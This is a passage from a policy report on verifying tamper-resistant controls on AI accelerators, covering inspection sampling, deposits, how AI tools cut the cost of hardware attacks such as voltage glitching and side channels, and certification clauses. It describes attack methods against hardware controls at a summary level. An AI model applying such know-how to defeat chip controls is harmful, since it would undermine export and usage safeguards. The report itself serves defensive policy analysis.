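| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Once a fleet is large, its size hardly affects the number of checks needed. In a fleet of a million accelerators, about 300 good checks could reveal cheating on 1% of the units, or 10,000 accelerators, which is the scale that Petrie worries about.

These figures rest on three assumptions:

- **Random choice.** Inspectors need a complete list of accelerators to choose from, and the owner must not know the choice in advance. Ansari considers a chip registry feasible in the near term.
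- **Honest access.** The owner must show the inspector the chosen unit, not a clean substitute.
- **Independent detection.** Missing one alteration must not make the inspector more likely to miss the next.

The assumption of independent detection is the easiest to overlook. It would probably fail, because an owner would probably alter every unit in the same way. If there is a 50% chance that the inspector's test cannot detect that method at all, 300 checks have only about a 48% chance of success, and no number of checks can raise it above 50%. Inspectors should therefore use several kinds of test rather than repeat one test more often.

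Checking seals and serial numbers is fairly cheap, but cutting accelerators open destroys them, and destroying 300 B300s would cost $21 million to $26 million at US server prices. A sensible inspection might check the seals on all 300 and open only a handful.

Inspection also makes financial liability possible. An owner could pay a deposit for each accelerator and lose it if inspectors found tampering. Suppose an owner of 10,000 accelerators alters 100 and gains $338,000 on each after costs, or $33.8 million in total. With a 95% chance of detection, a deposit of about $3,600 per accelerator would cancel the expected gain if the owner lost the deposits on the whole fleet. If the owner lost only the deposits on the altered units, each deposit would have to be about $356,000, several times the price of the hardware.

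A fleet-wide penalty is much cheaper for honest owners, but it doesn't deter an owner who alters the whole fleet, and one dishonest technician could cost an honest company $36 million. The deposit would also have to stay in force until a new owner replaced it, because lawful owners can quickly become sellers. Stan cites people in the trade who say the B300s on offer in November had been destined for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

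### How AI changes the cost of an attack

AI is reducing the time and expertise that attacks need. The evidence of this from 2026 is strong for finding flaws in software and chip designs, but much weaker for physical attacks.

In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for security bugs in three open-source projects that develop roots of trust, the components that check a system's firmware before it runs. Two of the projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, are candidates for the flexHEG's guarantee processor. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown bugs, although this total counts some bugs more than once. Each scan cost about $8 to $180.

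In a test with 34 known bugs, the agents found 10 with one Google model and 17 with another. With both models, they reported none of the seven bugs that concerned hardening, such as wiping secrets from memory, so they did worst on the bugs closest to tamper protection. They also didn't attack any physical hardware. But some such flaws would be permanent in a finished chip, because nobody can patch its circuits or its built-in start-up code.

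AI-assisted analysis can find faults in the tamper response itself. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes chip designs with a disabled defence against side channels, faulty control of secret wiping, and a path that carried secret keys to where software could read them. An accelerator with faulty wiping might detect an intrusion but fail to erase its keys.

AI can also find side channels in software. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI to discover 39 new ways for an ordinary iPhone app to infer what the user is doing. They excluded power consumption and radio emissions, the side channels that evaluation laboratories measure, and noted that their method would need new measuring tools to cover them.

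The best recent physical evidence comes from Keysight's *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), which tested two machine-learning methods for voltage glitching. In this attack, someone briefly disturbs a chip's power supply to cause an error the attacker can exploit. The difficult part is finding the right voltage, moment and duration. On encryption and program-flow targets, the new methods needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts and 26 to 1,237 times less time than established automated searches. They also got past a password check that the older methods failed to break within 5,000 attempts.

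That is a large improvement, but the target was easy. The researchers used three copies of one practice board, already had a way to disturb its power supply, and excluded lasers, probes and ion beams. An accelerator inside a sealed enclosure would be much harder to reach. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) states that AI agents reduce the cost of physical side-channel attacks and the expertise needed for them, but the pioneering example it describes dates from 2023.

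Even modest improvements could change a rating. Cutting a 180-hour search to seven hours, a 26-fold improvement, lowers the identification score for time from 3 points to 1 on ENISA's smartcard table. If AI guidance let a proficient person replace an expert in both phases, the attack's score would fall by 5 points, and a chip that scored exactly 31 would drop from High to Moderate. ENISA can also count complex, purpose-built analysis software as bespoke equipment, worth 5 points in identification, which makes little sense if an AI model can write the software in an afternoon.

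Attackers who use AI still need some skill. Operating an ion-beam machine counts as expert work on ENISA's scale even when the attack is well known, and good advice doesn't replace practice using the machine.

In the break-even model, AI mainly reduces F, because finding a weakness is largely intellectual work. If F in the first example falls from $5 million to $500,000, the attack breaks even at 63 units instead of 625. The cost of each repetition, c, should fall more slowly, since it includes machine time, ruined hardware and careful manual work. If c exceeds v, the attack never breaks even, however low F is. A requirement that sets a high minimum for exploitation should therefore stay useful longer than one that sets a high total score.

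Certifiers should recalculate scores at least once a year and let laboratories use the best available AI in their attacks. A product that passes by one point today is likely to fail before its owner replaces it, so the pass mark should also include a margin.

### Five candidate clauses

A certifier could evaluate every path that carries data the controls depend on, to rule out anything like the paperclip attack on the Ingenico terminal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an accelerator's external links would take computing effort equal to about 3.5% of an H100's capacity, or roughly $1,000 on a $30,000 accelerator. That is within the 5% they would accept if regulations required it. Manufacturers could object that the scope is open-ended, because data flows on into other companies' switches and servers. The certifier could limit the requirement to data that affects a signed report,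 a usage limit or a licence.

Laboratories should also test the accelerator inside a complete server, with its normal firmware, cooling and network connections. ENISA suggests one to three person-months for a card built on a certified chip, and a server would probably take longer. The laboratory would also need at least one server costing $570,000 or more, which the tests might ruin. A bigger problem is that one accelerator model goes into many different servers, and their firmware changes often, so the tested combination may soon be rare. Testing one standard server in full and then retesting only for later changes would keep the work manageable, though it could miss a flaw in an unusual combination.

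Public red-teaming would invite outsiders to attack the product for a reward. Giving them twenty accelerators would cost about $1.5 million at US server prices, before any prizes. The rewards of $10,000 to $100,000 that Drimer and colleagues proposed for terminals look small compared with a gain of up to $340,000 per unlocked B300, although most researchers would never sell to smugglers. A successful contest could also give criminals a method that works on accelerators nobody can repair, so organisers should start with the design files and prototypes, before mass production. MacDonald and colleagues already run their agents on proposed code changes in three projects, and they withhold details of unfixed bugs.

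Annual retesting would cost little compared with the hardware. Three person-months of work a year is a small expense for a product that sells hundreds of thousands of units, and an AI scan of the firmware adds a few hundred dollars. But after a failed retest, a regulator could have to either ignore the result or ban billions of dollars' worth of working accelerators. The PCI Security Standards Council has repeatedly postponed expiry dates, which suggests that regulators would be tempted to ignore the result. Agreeing in advance that a lower score means shorter licences and more inspections would give them a response they could use.

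Factory audits address the threat from states that most concerns Ansari, a backdoor that spreads through an entire production run. There are few places to audit, since TSMC, Samsung and Intel make most advanced chips, but each audit would need rare specialists and access to valuable trade secrets. A government could also order a manufacturer to hide a backdoor from the auditors, which a visit to a clean, well-run factory would not reveal. Auditors should therefore also use the random chip scans that Petrie and Aarne suggest. If every chip had the backdoor, one sufficiently detailed scan could expose it. If only 1% had it, auditors would need about 300 such scans for a 95% chance of finding it.
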